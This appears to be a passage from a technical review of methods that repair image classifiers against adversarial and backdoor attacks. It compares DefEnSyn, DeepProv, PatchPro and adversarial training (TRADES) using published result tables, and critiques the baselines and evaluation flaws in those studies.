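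### Searching for longer and longer programs

There are far too many programs to try them all. With 100 features and no constants, there are about 6 million one-instruction programs and 36 trillion two-instruction programs. Building up a program by always adding the best next instruction doesn't work either, because an instruction that helps alone can do harm in combination with others. DefEnSyn therefore uses short programs to learn which features are worth including in longer ones:

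1. Attack the original network on a repair set of 750 pictures, and store the features of each picture before and after the attack. The encoder has then done its work, and testing a program requires only the last layer.
2. Generate a million random one-instruction programs. Score each one by the number of attacked pictures it gets right plus $\lambda$ times the number of clean pictures it gets right.
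3. For each feature, average the scores of all the programs that overwrite it. Separately, average the scores of all the programs that use it as an input. Make features with high averages more likely to appear in that role.
4. Generate a million programs that are one instruction longer, using the new probabilities, and update the averages. Repeat this up to ten instructions, or stop when the total score of the 30 best programs rises by less than 1%.
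5. Keep the 30 best programs, with the condition that no two overwrite the same set of features.

As the algorithm is written, if one feature's programs correctly classify three more pictures on average than another's, step 3 is about 20 times as likely to choose the first feature as the second.

Unlike PRDNN and APRNN, DefEnSyn does not have to satisfy every constraint, so contradictory requirements lower the score but don't stop the search. It therefore guarantees nothing, even for the images in the repair set.

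At run time, the repaired network picks one of the 30 programs at random for each picture it receives, so two submissions of the same picture can be answered by different programs.

### Results against an attacker who can only send queries

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested DefEnSyn on ImageNet with the Square Attack, which recolors square areas of a picture and keeps a change if it makes the network's scores worse. The attacker could send many pictures and see the scores, but had no access to the weights, features or programs. The radius was 4/255, and each result is for 10,000 test pictures:

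| Network and defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Square | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, none | 79.7% | 7.7% | – |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial training | 66.1% | 52.0% | 49 hours |
| ConvNeXt, DefEnSyn | 79.5% | 77.4% | 1 hour |
| DeiT, none | 79.2% | 5.0% | – |
| DeiT, adversarial training | 67.2% | 54.4% | 45 hours |
| DeiT, DefEnSyn | 78.8% | 76.4% | 0.9 hours |

DefEnSyn did much better than adversarial training on every measure, and it added almost no time to classifying a picture. But the comparison covers only this type of attacker. Adversarially trained networks also resist attackers who can compute gradients, and Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen did not test DefEnSyn against them.

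The benefit also varied with the attack. Against Square with a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the change, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 71.0%, almost its clean accuracy. Against Sparse-RS, which changes a small number of pixels, its accuracy rose from 6.6% to 65.0%. Pixle, which rearranges pixels, still reduced the repaired network's accuracy from 70.0% to 40.8%. In each case, DefEnSyn built its programs using the same attack later used to test them, so these results do not show how well a repair transfers to an unexpected attack.

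### Why one program is not enough

With a single fixed program, accuracy under the Square attack did not improve. It rose as the number of programs grew and leveled off at around 20. DefEnSyn chooses its programs using adversarial examples for the original network. A program may well correct those, but the attacker can query the repaired network and find new ones.

Random selection makes that search much harder. Suppose a new square lowers the correct label's lead by 0.1, while switching from one program to another can raise or lower it by 0.5. The attacker can't tell whether the square or the switch changed the scores, so they will keep many useless squares and discard useful ones. Averaging the scores from repeated queries would reduce this problem for the attacker.

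To separate the effect of randomness from that of the search, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also compared DefEnSyn with two simpler versions on a ResNet-18, again under Square at 4/255. One ran a completely random program on each picture. The other searched for good programs but did not learn which features to prefer.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Square | Points lost to the attack |
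|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 5.2% | 66.7 |
| Completely random programs | 27.1% | 26.2% | 0.9 |
| Search without learned preferences | 69.9% | 59.8% | 10.1 |
| DefEnSyn | 70.8% | 65.0% | 5.8 |

The random programs ruined the network's clean accuracy, but the attack could hardly reduce it further. Randomness alone was therefore enough to stop this attack. The search helped mainly by finding programs that vary the scores without causing many errors on clean pictures.

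This would also explain why DefEnSyn needs so few repair examples. On a CIFAR-10 network under Square at 8/255, repairing with 10 pictures raised robust accuracy by almost 20 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. With 50 pictures, the gain was about 2 points larger and the loss fell to 1 point. Beyond 250 pictures, neither figure changed much.

The weight $\lambda$ had the expected effect on the same network:

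| Weight on clean accuracy | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Square |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 85.6% | 60.3% |
| λ = 0 | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| λ = 1 | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| λ = 5 | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| λ = 100 | 85.6% | 77.2% |

A weight of 1 recovered nearly all the clean accuracy with no measurable loss of robustness, so there is little reason to use another value. Even at a weight of 100, where one clean image counts as much as a hundred attacked ones, robust accuracy rose by 17 points.

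However, the unrepaired network's accuracy, 85.6% on clean inputs and 60.3% under attack, looks more like that of an adversarially trained network than an ordinary one. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen name its architecture but don't say how it was trained, so the gains from small repair sets may not carry over to an ordinary network.

### A backdoor needs only one program

A backdoor trigger does not adapt to the repair, so it tests whether a program can correct features without the help of randomness. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen used a small CIFAR-10 network from the NNrepair experiments, with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger:

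| Repair | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 15.9% |
| NNrepair, intermediate layer | 72.3% | 16.7% |
| NNrepair, last layer | 71.7% | 19.7% |
| DefEnSyn, 30 programs | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| DefEnSyn, best program only | 70.7% | 43.1% |

Here the single best program did better than a random choice among 30, because the random choice had no search to disrupt and the other 29 programs were weaker. The best program gained 27 points, compared with NNrepair's 4, so rewriting features can correct real errors. But the repaired network still misclassified more than half of the triggered pictures.

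### How DeepProv chooses what to correct

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) can change units in any layer. It starts by recording an *inference provenance graph* for each of many clean and attacked inputs. The graph's nodes are the active units, with their values, and its edges are the weights connecting them. In a convolutional layer, a node is a whole channel.

Comparing the two groups of graphs gives the average value of each node and how often it is active. DeepProv also trains a second network to tell clean graphs from attacked ones, which it did with 99% accuracy, and calculates how much each node contributed to that decision. It then selects two kinds of nodes. Those that are active only under attack are set to zero. Those whose average value changes under attack, and which mattered to the second network's decision, are moved toward a reference value:

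$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha\,(a_{\text{ref}} - a).$$

The reference $a_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the node's average value on clean inputs. If the clean values are widely spread, DeepProv uses one of the most common values. It does not correct a node whose value differs from the reference by more than the typical difference between clean and attacked inputs, to avoid disturbing inputs that normally produce a very different value.

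Suppose a node averages 1.2 on clean pictures and the typical difference is 0.8. If a picture gives the node a value of 1.9, the gap is 0.7, which is below 0.8, so DeepProv corrects it. The new value is 1.55 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.2 with $\alpha = 1$. DeepProv would leave a value of 2.5 unchanged because its gap is 1.3. This example follows the paper's description in words. The paper's printed formula also multiplies by the sign of the gap, which would push a value that is already too low even lower.

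Ben Hmida and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1$ worked best for every network. At this setting, a corrected node has the same output for every input within the permitted gap, so the repair works largely by discarding information that the attack can manipulate.

DeepProv tests each correction and scores it by adding the change in clean accuracy to the average change in accuracy under attack. A correction that lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises average accuracy under attack by 5 scores +3. DeepProv then applies the corrections with positive scores, starting with the highest, and drops any that lower the running total. It does this for each layer and then combines the layers.

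### DeepProv's results by attack and layer

The tests used three attacks that compute gradients from the network's weights (FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR, one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack) and three that do not. Of these, SPSA and Square rely on queries, and SIT is designed to produce examples that transfer between networks. For each attack, Ben Hmida and colleagues built a separate repair and tested it against that same attack:

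| Attack | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, before | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.9% | 73.1% | 11.1% | 64.7% |
| PGD | 3.5% | 74.6% | 3.1% | 63.3% |
| APGD-DLR | 40.6% | 62.8% | 4.1% | 26.3% |
| SPSA | 4.1% | 87.5% | 24.1% | 44.2% |
| Square | 38.4% | 58.3% | 4.1% | 37.6% |
| SIT | 53.3% | 78.7% | 0.8% | 17.7% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points on MNIST and by 1.9 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. DeepProv also improved two malware detectors, one from 52.6% to 87.9% under attack and the other from almost zero to 84.3%. Adversarial training did about 2 points better on both.

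The image results are doubtful measurements of robustness. The attack radius went up to 0.3 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes are less than 0.3 apart, so an attacker could turn one into the other. The best network on RobustBench reaches only 75% at 8/255 (about 0.03), so an ordinary ResNet-18 with a few reset nodes is very unlikely to withstand PGD on 63% of pictures at 0.3. Ben Hmida and colleagues do not say whether they reran the attacks on the repaired network. If they reused examples made for the original network, the table shows only that the repair corrects that network's failures on those examples.

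How well a repair worked also depended heavily on the attack used to build it. On MNIST, a repair built with PGD reached 73.8% under FGSM, but one built with APGD-DLR reached only 9.2% under FGSM and 6.2% under PGD. On the ResNet-18, a repair built with Square reached only 11.3% under FGSM. A repair built with the wrong attack may therefore gain the operator almost nothing.

On MNIST, most of the improvement came from correcting the picture itself, which the paper calls layer 0. Correcting only this layer raised accuracy under FGSM from 5.3% to 63.7%, while correcting only the next layer raised it to 10.8%. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST picture are blank for almost every digit, so an attack that tints them is easy to recognize and undo. An attacker who knew about the repair could avoid changing those pixels.

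The ResNet-18 results show a different pattern. The paper's figures for individual layers start from slightly different values:

| Layer corrected | FGSM | PGD | APGD-DLR | Square | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| First convolution | 14.3% | 11.1% | 3.4% | 21.5% | 11.8% |
| First normalization | 21.0% | 21.0% | 3.3% | 26.3% | 10.7% |
| Block with 64 channels | 35.2% | 13.0% | 16.9% | 25.9% | 13.3% |
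| Block with 128 channels | 45.3% | 60.7% | 25.1% | 36.1% | 10.0% |
| Block with 256 channels | 58.2% | 46.2% | 3.5% | 20.9% | 10.0% |
| Block with 512 channels | 11.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Final pooling | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| All layers | 64.7% | 63.3% | 26.3% | 37.6% | 17.7% |

In the ResNet-18, the middle blocks mattered most, and the last two layers made almost no difference against gradient attacks. Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that early layers matter most, which fits their MNIST results better than their ResNet-18 results. They also report an average gain of about 55% from repairing one layer. In their tables, the best single layer for each attack gives an average gain of 39 points on MNIST and 31 on the ResNet-18.

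In the SIT results, four of the single-layer repairs reached almost exactly 10% accuracy on attacked pictures. They may have corrected nothing, because with ten equally common classes, a network that gives every attacked picture the same label is also right 10% of the time.

### Adding DeepProv to adversarial training

Ben Hmida and colleagues also applied DeepProv to networks that they had trained with the method of Bartoldson and colleagues:

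| Network and defense | FGSM | PGD | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 76.9% | 73.4% | 79.2% |
| MNIST, DeepProv | 73.1% | 74.6% | 62.8% |
| MNIST, both | 92.0% | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 34.7% | 35.2% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-18, DeepProv | 64.7% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-18, both | 55.7% | 45.2% | 23.1% |

DeepProv improved the adversarially trained network in every case. On the ResNet-18, however, combining the two methods did worse than applying DeepProv to an ordinary network, by as much as 18 points under PGD. Attacks may leave a more distinctive pattern in an ordinary network, which would make their effects easier to undo. If so, DeepProv would look strong in these tests without making the network harder to attack again.

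### Deciding when to correct

DeepProv's corrections worked poorly on the ResNet-18 when applied to every picture, because the network's clean activations vary too much for one reference value to suit them all. Ben Hmida and colleagues therefore added a detector and corrected only the pictures it flagged, which means the repair can be no more reliable than the detector.

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) describe a detector based on the same kind of graph. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% of pictures attacked with PGD when set to flag 1% of clean ones. They did not test it against an attacker who tries to fool both the detector and the classifier. They measured 16 to 21 seconds to extract the graph for one picture, although elsewhere they estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds. They recommend the current version for offline analysis because it is too slow for live use. Building a DeepProv repair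 took from 2 minutes to 23 hours, depending mostly on how long the attack took to run.

Newer methods apply the same idea to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. *ATAC* (2025) encodes several transformed copies of a picture and uses the differences between their features and the original's to estimate a correction. It applies the correction only if those differences point in a consistent direction, so most clean pictures are not corrected. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) flags suspicious pictures, then makes small changes to their pixels to bring the model's internal activity closer to its normal range.

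## Comparing retraining and patching on the same failures

The most direct comparison of retraining and patching is in *ADVREPAIR* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the PatchPro paper. Chi and colleagues gave TRADES, PatchPro and five other repair methods the same lists of 50 to 1,000 failures and scored the results with the five measures defined earlier. They presented the final version, which adds Tiny ImageNet, at the software engineering conference ICSE in May 2025.

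PatchPro did best in almost every test, often by a large margin. But judging by the running times, TRADES probably used only the listed failures for training, although Zhang and colleagues designed it for a full training set. The results are therefore useful mainly to an operator who has the failures but not the training data.

### The set-up

For the image tasks, Chi and colleagues used PGD to find 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 failures of an ordinary network. They repaired the network with each method and ran AutoAttack on the repaired network at the same radius. Each run had a time limit of 10,000 seconds. PRDNN and APRNN require choosing a layer, so Chi and colleagues tried every eligible layer and reported the best result. They ran TRADES with its default parameters for 200 epochs and kept the network with the best performance, but did not say how they measured performance.

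The other methods were CARE, REASSURE and ART (abstraction refinement-guided training). Like PatchPro, ART lowers a verifier's bound by gradient descent and cuts a region into smaller boxes when the bound is too loose. PatchPro's rule for choosing the cut comes from ART. However, ART changes the original network's weights, so one set of weights has to satisfy the bounds for all the failures at once.

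### TRADES on MNIST

Chi and colleagues repaired three MNIST networks. The small fully connected one has four layers of 50 units and one of 32, with a clean accuracy of 96.6%. The larger one has 200 units in place of 50 and reaches 97.2%. The convolutional network has a single convolutional layer with 16 filters, followed by 100 units, and reaches 98.3%. (The paper's appendix prints the last two accuracies the other way round, which does not fit its other tables.)

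How well TRADES worked depended on both the network and the radius. In each cell, the first figure is the share of listed failures that it fixed, and the second is the share of test pictures that withstood AutoAttack afterwards:

| Network and radius | 50 failures | 200 failures | 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.05 | 100% / 87.0% | 88.0% / 89.9% | 91.2% / 92.1% |
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 94.0% / 44.9% | 91.5% / 53.3% | 92.8% / 67.8% |
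| Convolutional, 0.3 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.6% / 0% |
| Larger fully connected, 0.05 | 98.0% / 53.5% | 73.0% / 57.0% | 71.9% / 66.2% |
| Larger fully connected, 0.1 | 8.0% / 1.8% | 15.5% / 4.9% | 26.4% / 9.2% |
| Larger fully connected, 0.3 | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 0% | 4.8% / 0% |

At a radius of 0.05, TRADES did well on the convolutional network with as few as 50 failures, and it lost less than a point of clean accuracy. At 0.1 it still fixed over 90% of the listed failures, but far fewer test images withstood a new attack. At 0.3 it achieved nothing. Giving it more failures consistently improved results on unseen images at the two smaller radii.

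An ordinary network already resists some attacks at a radius as small as 0.05, so the scores at that radius include some robustness that was there before repair. The tables omit the unrepaired networks, and the other methods' results suggest conflicting baselines. On the larger fully connected network, CARE fixed only 10% of 200 failures, but 37.9% of test pictures withstood AutoAttack after the repair. REASSURE, which should leave most test pictures unaffected, scored 0%. TRADES scored 57.0%, so its gain could be anywhere from 19 to 57 points.

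In 14 of 15 runs on the small network, TRADES cut clean accuracy by 86.8 points, to 9.8%. The MNIST test set has 980 zeros and 982 fours among its 10,000 digits, so the retrained network was almost certainly giving every picture the same label. Its other scores fit this explanation. With 200 failures at radius 0.05, it labeled 3.5% of the listed failures correctly, and exactly 3.5% of the repaired balls withstood AutoAttack, since no attack can change the label if the network always gives the same one. Mądry and colleagues had seen small networks collapse in the same way under PGD training. The exception was the run with 50 failures at 0.05, which fixed 54% of them and lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy.

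ART failed on all three networks, with drawdowns of 86 to 89 points. In different runs, the network classified 8.9%, 10.1% or 11.3% of test pictures correctly under attack. These figures match the shares of fives (892), nines (1,009) and ones (1,135) in the test set, as they would if the network gave every picture the same label. On the convolutional network, ART also ran out of time or memory at 500 failures. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, however, ART provably enforced the safety rule and corrected all 5,000 counterexamples held back for testing. Those networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input space into smaller regions works well. With 784 inputs the bounds stay loose, and training may lower them most easily by shrinking the weights until the network ignores its input.

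### The patching methods on MNIST

The next table gives all the methods' results for 200 failures of the convolutional network at radius 0.1:

| Method | Listed failures fixed | Other examples from the same balls fixed | Drawdown | Repaired balls that withstood AutoAttack | Test pictures that withstood AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0% | 21.8% | 2.8 points | 0.5% | 8.2% | 8 s |
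| PRDNN | 100% | 73.2% | 2.2 points | 0% | 0% | 41 s |
| APRNN | 100% | 46.1% | 0.3 points | 0.5% | 9.2% | 179 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 13.0% | 0.0 points | 0% | 0% | 1,801 s |
| ART | 20.0% | 20.0% | 88.5 points | 11.0% | 9.8% | 1,108 s |
| TRADES | 91.5% | 96.5% | 0.4 points | 62.0% | 53.3% | 18 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points | 100% | 98% | 75 s |

PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE corrected all 200 failures, as guaranteed, but AutoAttack found a new adversarial example in almost every ball. TRADES missed 17 of the failures but made 62% of the balls resistant to AutoAttack. An operator who cares about new attacks would prefer TRADES to all three, even with only 200 training pictures. PatchPro did better still, but its test score depends on information about which patches belong to an attacked picture, which a deployed system may not have.

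The scores for other examples from the same balls are probably too high for every method. CARE fixed 21.8% of these examples but none of the listed failures, so the other examples were evidently easier to correct.

Drawdown varied much more with the network and the radius. These figures are again for 200 failures:

| Network | Method | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
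| Convolutional | PRDNN | 1.0 | 2.2 | 36.8 |
| Convolutional | APRNN | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Convolutional | TRADES | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Larger fully connected | PRDNN | 1.0 | 6.1 | 28.5 |
| Larger fully connected | APRNN | 28.1 | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| Larger fully connected | TRADES | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Small fully connected | PRDNN | 39.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Small fully connected | APRNN | 66.2 | 63.9 | 54.2 |
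| Small fully connected | TRADES | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

PRDNN did little harm to the convolutional network at radii of 0.05 and 0.1 but ruined it at 0.3, probably because larger alterations move an image's features further from those of a normal digit, so the solver has to change the weights more to correct the error. On the small network, APRNN fixed none of the 200 failures at any radius and still lost more than half of the clean accuracy, so an operator would do better to keep the original network.

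PatchPro and REASSURE had zero drawdown in every run that finished. CARE usually lost little accuracy, but it never fixed more than 18% of the listed failures on any of the three networks.

### CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Chi and colleagues repaired a VGG19 with 93.4% clean accuracy and a ResNet-18 with 88.3%. They used PatchPro's version for large networks, which does not prove that whole balls of pictures are safe. The table shows the results for 200 failures:

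| Method | VGG19 at 4/255: failures fixed | Drawdown | Test pictures that withstood AutoAttack | ResNet-18 at 8/255: failures fixed | Drawdown | Test pictures that withstood AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 4.0% | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 0% |
| PRDNN | 100% | 30.3 | 0% | 100% | 12.2 | 0% |
| APRNN | 100% | 29.3 | 0% | 100% | 7.6 | 0% |
| TRADES | 95.0% | 29.8 | 2.9% | 99.5% | 29.2 | 5.4% |
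| PatchPro | 100% | 0.0 | 93.4% | 100% | 0.0 | 88.3% |

PRDNN and APRNN again scored 100% on the listed failures but 0% under new attacks, both in the repaired balls and on test images. They also fixed between half and four fifths of the other stored adversarial examples from the same balls, so success on stored examples was again a poor guide to robustness.

TRADES fixed at least 92% of the listed failures in every run, at both radii. But it greatly reduced clean accuracy, and the resulting networks correctly classified at most 6.7% of test images under AutoAttack.

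As the repair set grew, drawdown fell for TRADES and generally rose for APRNN. These are the figures at 4/255, in percentage points:

| Network | Method | 50 failures | 100 failures | 200 failures | 500 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | TRADES | 46.0 | 35.3 | 29.8 | 14.7 |
| VGG19 | APRNN | 14.2 | 20.0 | 29.3 | 48.7 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 43.0 | 51.7 | 33.0 | 12.9 |
| ResNet-18 | APRNN | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

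TRADES uses each new failure as another training image, which also helps keep the network accurate, whereas APRNN adds another set of constraints on the same layer. On the VGG19, the two methods had equal drawdown at about 200 failures. With 1,000 failures at 8/255, APRNN's drawdown on that network reached 82.1 points, leaving its accuracy close to random guessing.

The first version of the paper reports negative drawdowns for TRADES with 1,000 failures, which would mean that retraining improved clean accuracy. The figures imply that the ResNet-18's clean accuracy at 4/255 rose from 88.3% to 99.5% after training on 1,000 images, which is not credible. TRADES also fixed 99.5% of the listed failures in this run. The two figures also match for the VGG19 at 4/255, at 96.7%, so Chi and colleagues probably measured these accuracies on the repair set by mistake. In the final version, the ResNet-18's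 drawdown at 4/255 falls from 43.4 points with 50 failures to 10.1 with 1,000.

Retraining on more failures did not make the network more robust on unseen pictures. On the VGG19 at 4/255, 3.6% of test pictures withstood AutoAttack after retraining on 50 failures, and 3.4% after retraining on 1,000. A thousand pictures were enough to limit the damage from TRADES but far too few to make the network robust on photographs.

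The final version of the paper also includes a test of PatchPro with a single patch for all the failures. This variant fixed only 8% to 18% of the listed CIFAR-10 failures, far fewer than TRADES, and at most 7.9% of test pictures withstood AutoAttack. PatchPro's lead therefore depends on giving each failure its own patch and switching on the right ones. TRADES has the much harder task of fitting every failure into one set of weights.

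### Tiny ImageNet

Of the patching methods, Chi and colleagues tested only CARE and PatchPro on Tiny ImageNet, with 500 or 1,000 failures. CARE fixed none of them. PatchPro fixed all of them without any drawdown, and every repaired ball withstood AutoAttack. TRADES also fixed every listed failure, but it destroyed most of the networks' clean accuracy, which had been 64.4% for the Wide ResNet-101-2 and 68.2% for the ResNet-152:

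| Network and radius | Failures | TRADES drawdown | Repaired balls that withstood AutoAttack | Test pictures that withstood AutoAttack | TRADES time | PatchPro time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 2/255 | 500 | 46.8 points | 100% | 6.6% | 5,041 s | 2,030 s |
| Wide ResNet, 2/255 | 1,000 | 43.2 points | 100% | 7.3% | 7,089 s | 3,261 s |
| Wide ResNet, 4/255 | 500 | 51.8 points | 97.6% | 1.8% | 4,986 s | 1,732 s |
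| Wide ResNet, 4/255 | 1,000 | 49.5 points | 97.2% | 2.1% | 6,976 s | 3,221 s |
| ResNet-152, 2/255 | 500 | 64.5 points | 100% | 5.2% | 4,668 s | 2,220 s |
| ResNet-152, 2/255 | 1,000 | 62.6 points | 99.9% | 6.1% | 7,504 s | 4,704 s |
| ResNet-152, 4/255 | 500 | 64.5 points | 97.6% | 1.3% | 4,624 s | 2,336 s |
| ResNet-152, 4/255 | 1,000 | 63.6 points | 98.5% | 2.0% | 7,500 s | 4,367 s |

The retrained ResNet-152 appears to have memorized its training pictures. It resisted attacks on nearly all of them but classified at most 5.6% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so 500 failures provide an average of two or three pictures per class.

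Chi and colleagues may not have scored the two methods in the same way. With 500 failures at 2/255, the ResNet-152 had 3.7% clean accuracy left, but 5.2% of test pictures supposedly withstood the attack. That is possible under the formula for this measure, which compares labels with the original network's answers. But PatchPro's scores on the same measure exactly equal its clean accuracy, 64.4% and 68.2%, which suggests that Chi and colleagues used the true labels for those scores.

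### Running times

TRADES was faster than PatchPro on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 1,000 failures, it took 80 seconds on the convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.1, compared with 700 for PatchPro. On the ResNet-18 at 8/255 it took 791 seconds, compared with 5,325.

On Tiny ImageNet, PatchPro took 35% to 63% as long as TRADES. TRADES attacks every picture in every epoch, and each attack step runs forward and backward through all the layers of a very deep network. In the final version of the paper, PatchPro's patches for large networks are single linear layers that take the penultimate layer's features as input. Once PatchPro has sampled those features, the time needed to train a patch hardly depends on how deep the network is.

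Among the methods with guarantees for listed points, the fastest depended on the network. With 1,000 failures at 0.05, PRDNN took nine minutes on the convolutional MNIST network and APRNN took 27 minutes. On the larger fully connected network, PRDNN took 69 minutes and APRNN took 92. REASSURE was much slower, taking over two hours for 200 failures of the larger network at 0.05 and running out of time or memory with 500 failures. On CIFAR-10, PRDNN did not finish with 500 failures or more.

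CARE was usually the quickest method, but its speed is of little value when it fixes so few failures.

### What TRADES trained on

Chi and colleagues do not state the training data or the training radius for TRADES, but their running times strongly suggest that the data did not include all 60,000 MNIST training digits. On the convolutional MNIST network at 0.05, TRADES took 4.3 seconds with 50 failures and 80.9 seconds with 1,000, or about 19 times as long for 20 times as many failures. If every epoch had also gone through the full training set, another 950 pictures would have barely changed the time.

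The Tiny ImageNet times include a larger fixed amount of time. Going from 500 to 1,000 failures added about 2,000 to 2,900 seconds, so about 1,700 to 3,000 seconds did not depend on the number of failures. Testing the network after each of the 200 epochs to pick the best version could account for this. At the measured time per picture, training on all 100,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures would have taken at least four and a half days, so it cannot be the explanation.

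TRADES must also have started from the existing network's weights. After training on 50 failures at 0.05, the convolutional network still had a clean accuracy of 97.5%, and no network of this kind learns to classify digits that well from 50 examples. The baseline was therefore adversarial fine-tuning on the repair set alone, which is much weaker than ordinary TRADES training. The original TRADES network, trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, scored 53% in a later AutoAttack test at a radius of about 8/255, compared with 2% to 6% here.

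The default TRADES settings were designed for training networks from scratch. According to a copy of the TRADES code page on Ecosyste.ms, the scripts train a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers on MNIST. Step sizes suited to training a large network this way can easily be too large for fine-tuning a finished one on 50 pictures. Some of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from poor settings rather than the shortage of data. Chi and colleagues tried every layer for PRDNN and APRNN but report no similar search for TRADES.

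The training radius may also have been wrong. On the two larger MNIST networks, TRADES's drawdown was nearly the same at 0.05 and 0.3, although training against an attack six times as large should have increased it. Its success against attacks also disappeared as the radius grew. Training at one small radius every time, such as the 0.031 that Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, would produce both results. The original TRADES network for MNIST withstood AutoAttack on 92% of test digits at 0.3, while the fine-tuned networks scored zero or gave every digit the same label. If TRADES did train at a small radius, the results at 0.3 don't show how it would do with 1,000 failures and the right radius.

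A full-data baseline was feasible for MNIST. At the measured speed, training the convolutional network for 200 epochs on all 60,000 digits would have taken about 80 minutes, well within the limit of 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 200 epochs would have taken 11 hours by the same calculation, but 50 epochs would just have fitted within the limit.

Limiting TRADES to the listed failures is reasonable if the training data is unavailable. PatchPro is intended for repair with limited data, so all the methods should receive the same pictures. Under those conditions, the comparison supports the conclusion that fine-tuning with TRADES on a few hundred failures can work for a simple network at a small radius, but that on photographs the network loses too much accuracy to be useful. An operator who has the full training set needs a different comparison, in which TRADES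 trains on all of it at the radius of the attack.

### The zeros on CIFAR-10

One set of TRADES scores remains unexplained. On Tiny ImageNet, 97% to 100% of the balls it repaired withstood AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, 0.0% did, for both networks, at both radii and for every number of failures, even though TRADES had fixed at least 92% of the listed failures.

The radius cannot explain the gap, because both sets of experiments include 4/255. The Tiny ImageNet networks are larger and can memorize more, so they might be expected to do better, but not by so much. The CIFAR-10 scores of zero also conflict with other scores in the same table. After training on 1,000 failures at 8/255, the ResNet-18 withstood AutoAttack on 5.2% of unseen test pictures. At that rate, it should have withstood the attack on about 52 of the 1,000 repaired balls, and probably more, since it had trained on them.

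Before repair, the test pictures were probably as vulnerable as those in the repair set, which contains only pictures on which an attack had already succeeded. CARE's repairs hardly changed the network, and AutoAttack succeeded on every test picture afterward. The way the repair set was selected therefore does not resolve the conflict.

Some of the zeros cannot be measurements. The first version of the paper gives PRDNN 0.0% for its repaired balls with 500 and 1,000 failures of the VGG19 at 4/255, although PRDNN never produced a repaired network in either case. The zeros for TRADES may also be placeholders or the result of an evaluation error, so they are not reliable evidence against retraining until someone reruns AutoAttack on the retrained networks. PRDNN's zeros with 200 failures or fewer are more plausible, because it also scored 0% on the test pictures and on the convolutional MNIST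 network at 0.1.

### Other comparisons

Few other studies test both approaches on the same task. Those that do include the two studies of run-time repair, in which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen compared DefEnSyn with adversarial training, and Ben Hmida and colleagues compared DeepProv with it.

In the PatchPro experiments, Chi and colleagues ran new attacks on every repaired network, but their retraining baseline had too little data. The DefEnSyn and DeepProv studies had stronger retraining baselines, but the DefEnSyn tests covered only attackers who can send queries, and the DeepProv tests may not have included new attacks on the repaired networks.

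Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PatchPro, describe repair as complementary to existing defenses. They say adversarial training prepares a network for a specific threat before deployment, while repair uses failures that appear afterwards, so their overview of ten repair methods leaves out adversarial training. They rate PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE as the least efficient of the methods with guarantees, which matches the running times on MNIST.

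On this view, the obvious experiment would be to train a network with TRADES on the full data set, collect the remaining failures, and patch those. Ben Hmida and colleagues tried something similar and found that DeepProv improved adversarially trained networks. Chi and colleagues started from ordinary networks, so their results do not show how much PatchPro would improve a network that is already robust.

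## Testing a repaired network against an attacker who knows the repair

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. When PGD fails on a picture, the ball around that picture may contain no adversarial examples, or PGD may have missed them. A repair can make PGD more likely to miss them, because PGD computes each step from the network's response to tiny changes in the picture, and many repairs alter that response.

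### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* means that a network's gradients no longer help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist. DeepProv's correction of internal nodes could cause it. In the earlier example, DeepProv resets a node to 1.2 whenever its value is between 0.4 and 2.0. The next layer receives 1.2 whether an altered picture raises the node to 1.8 or to 1.95, so the gradient through this node is zero and doesn't direct PGD to raise it further. Above 2.0, the correction no longer applies and the next layer receives the full altered value. An attacker who leaves the correction out when computing the gradient would keep raising the node until it passed 2.0.

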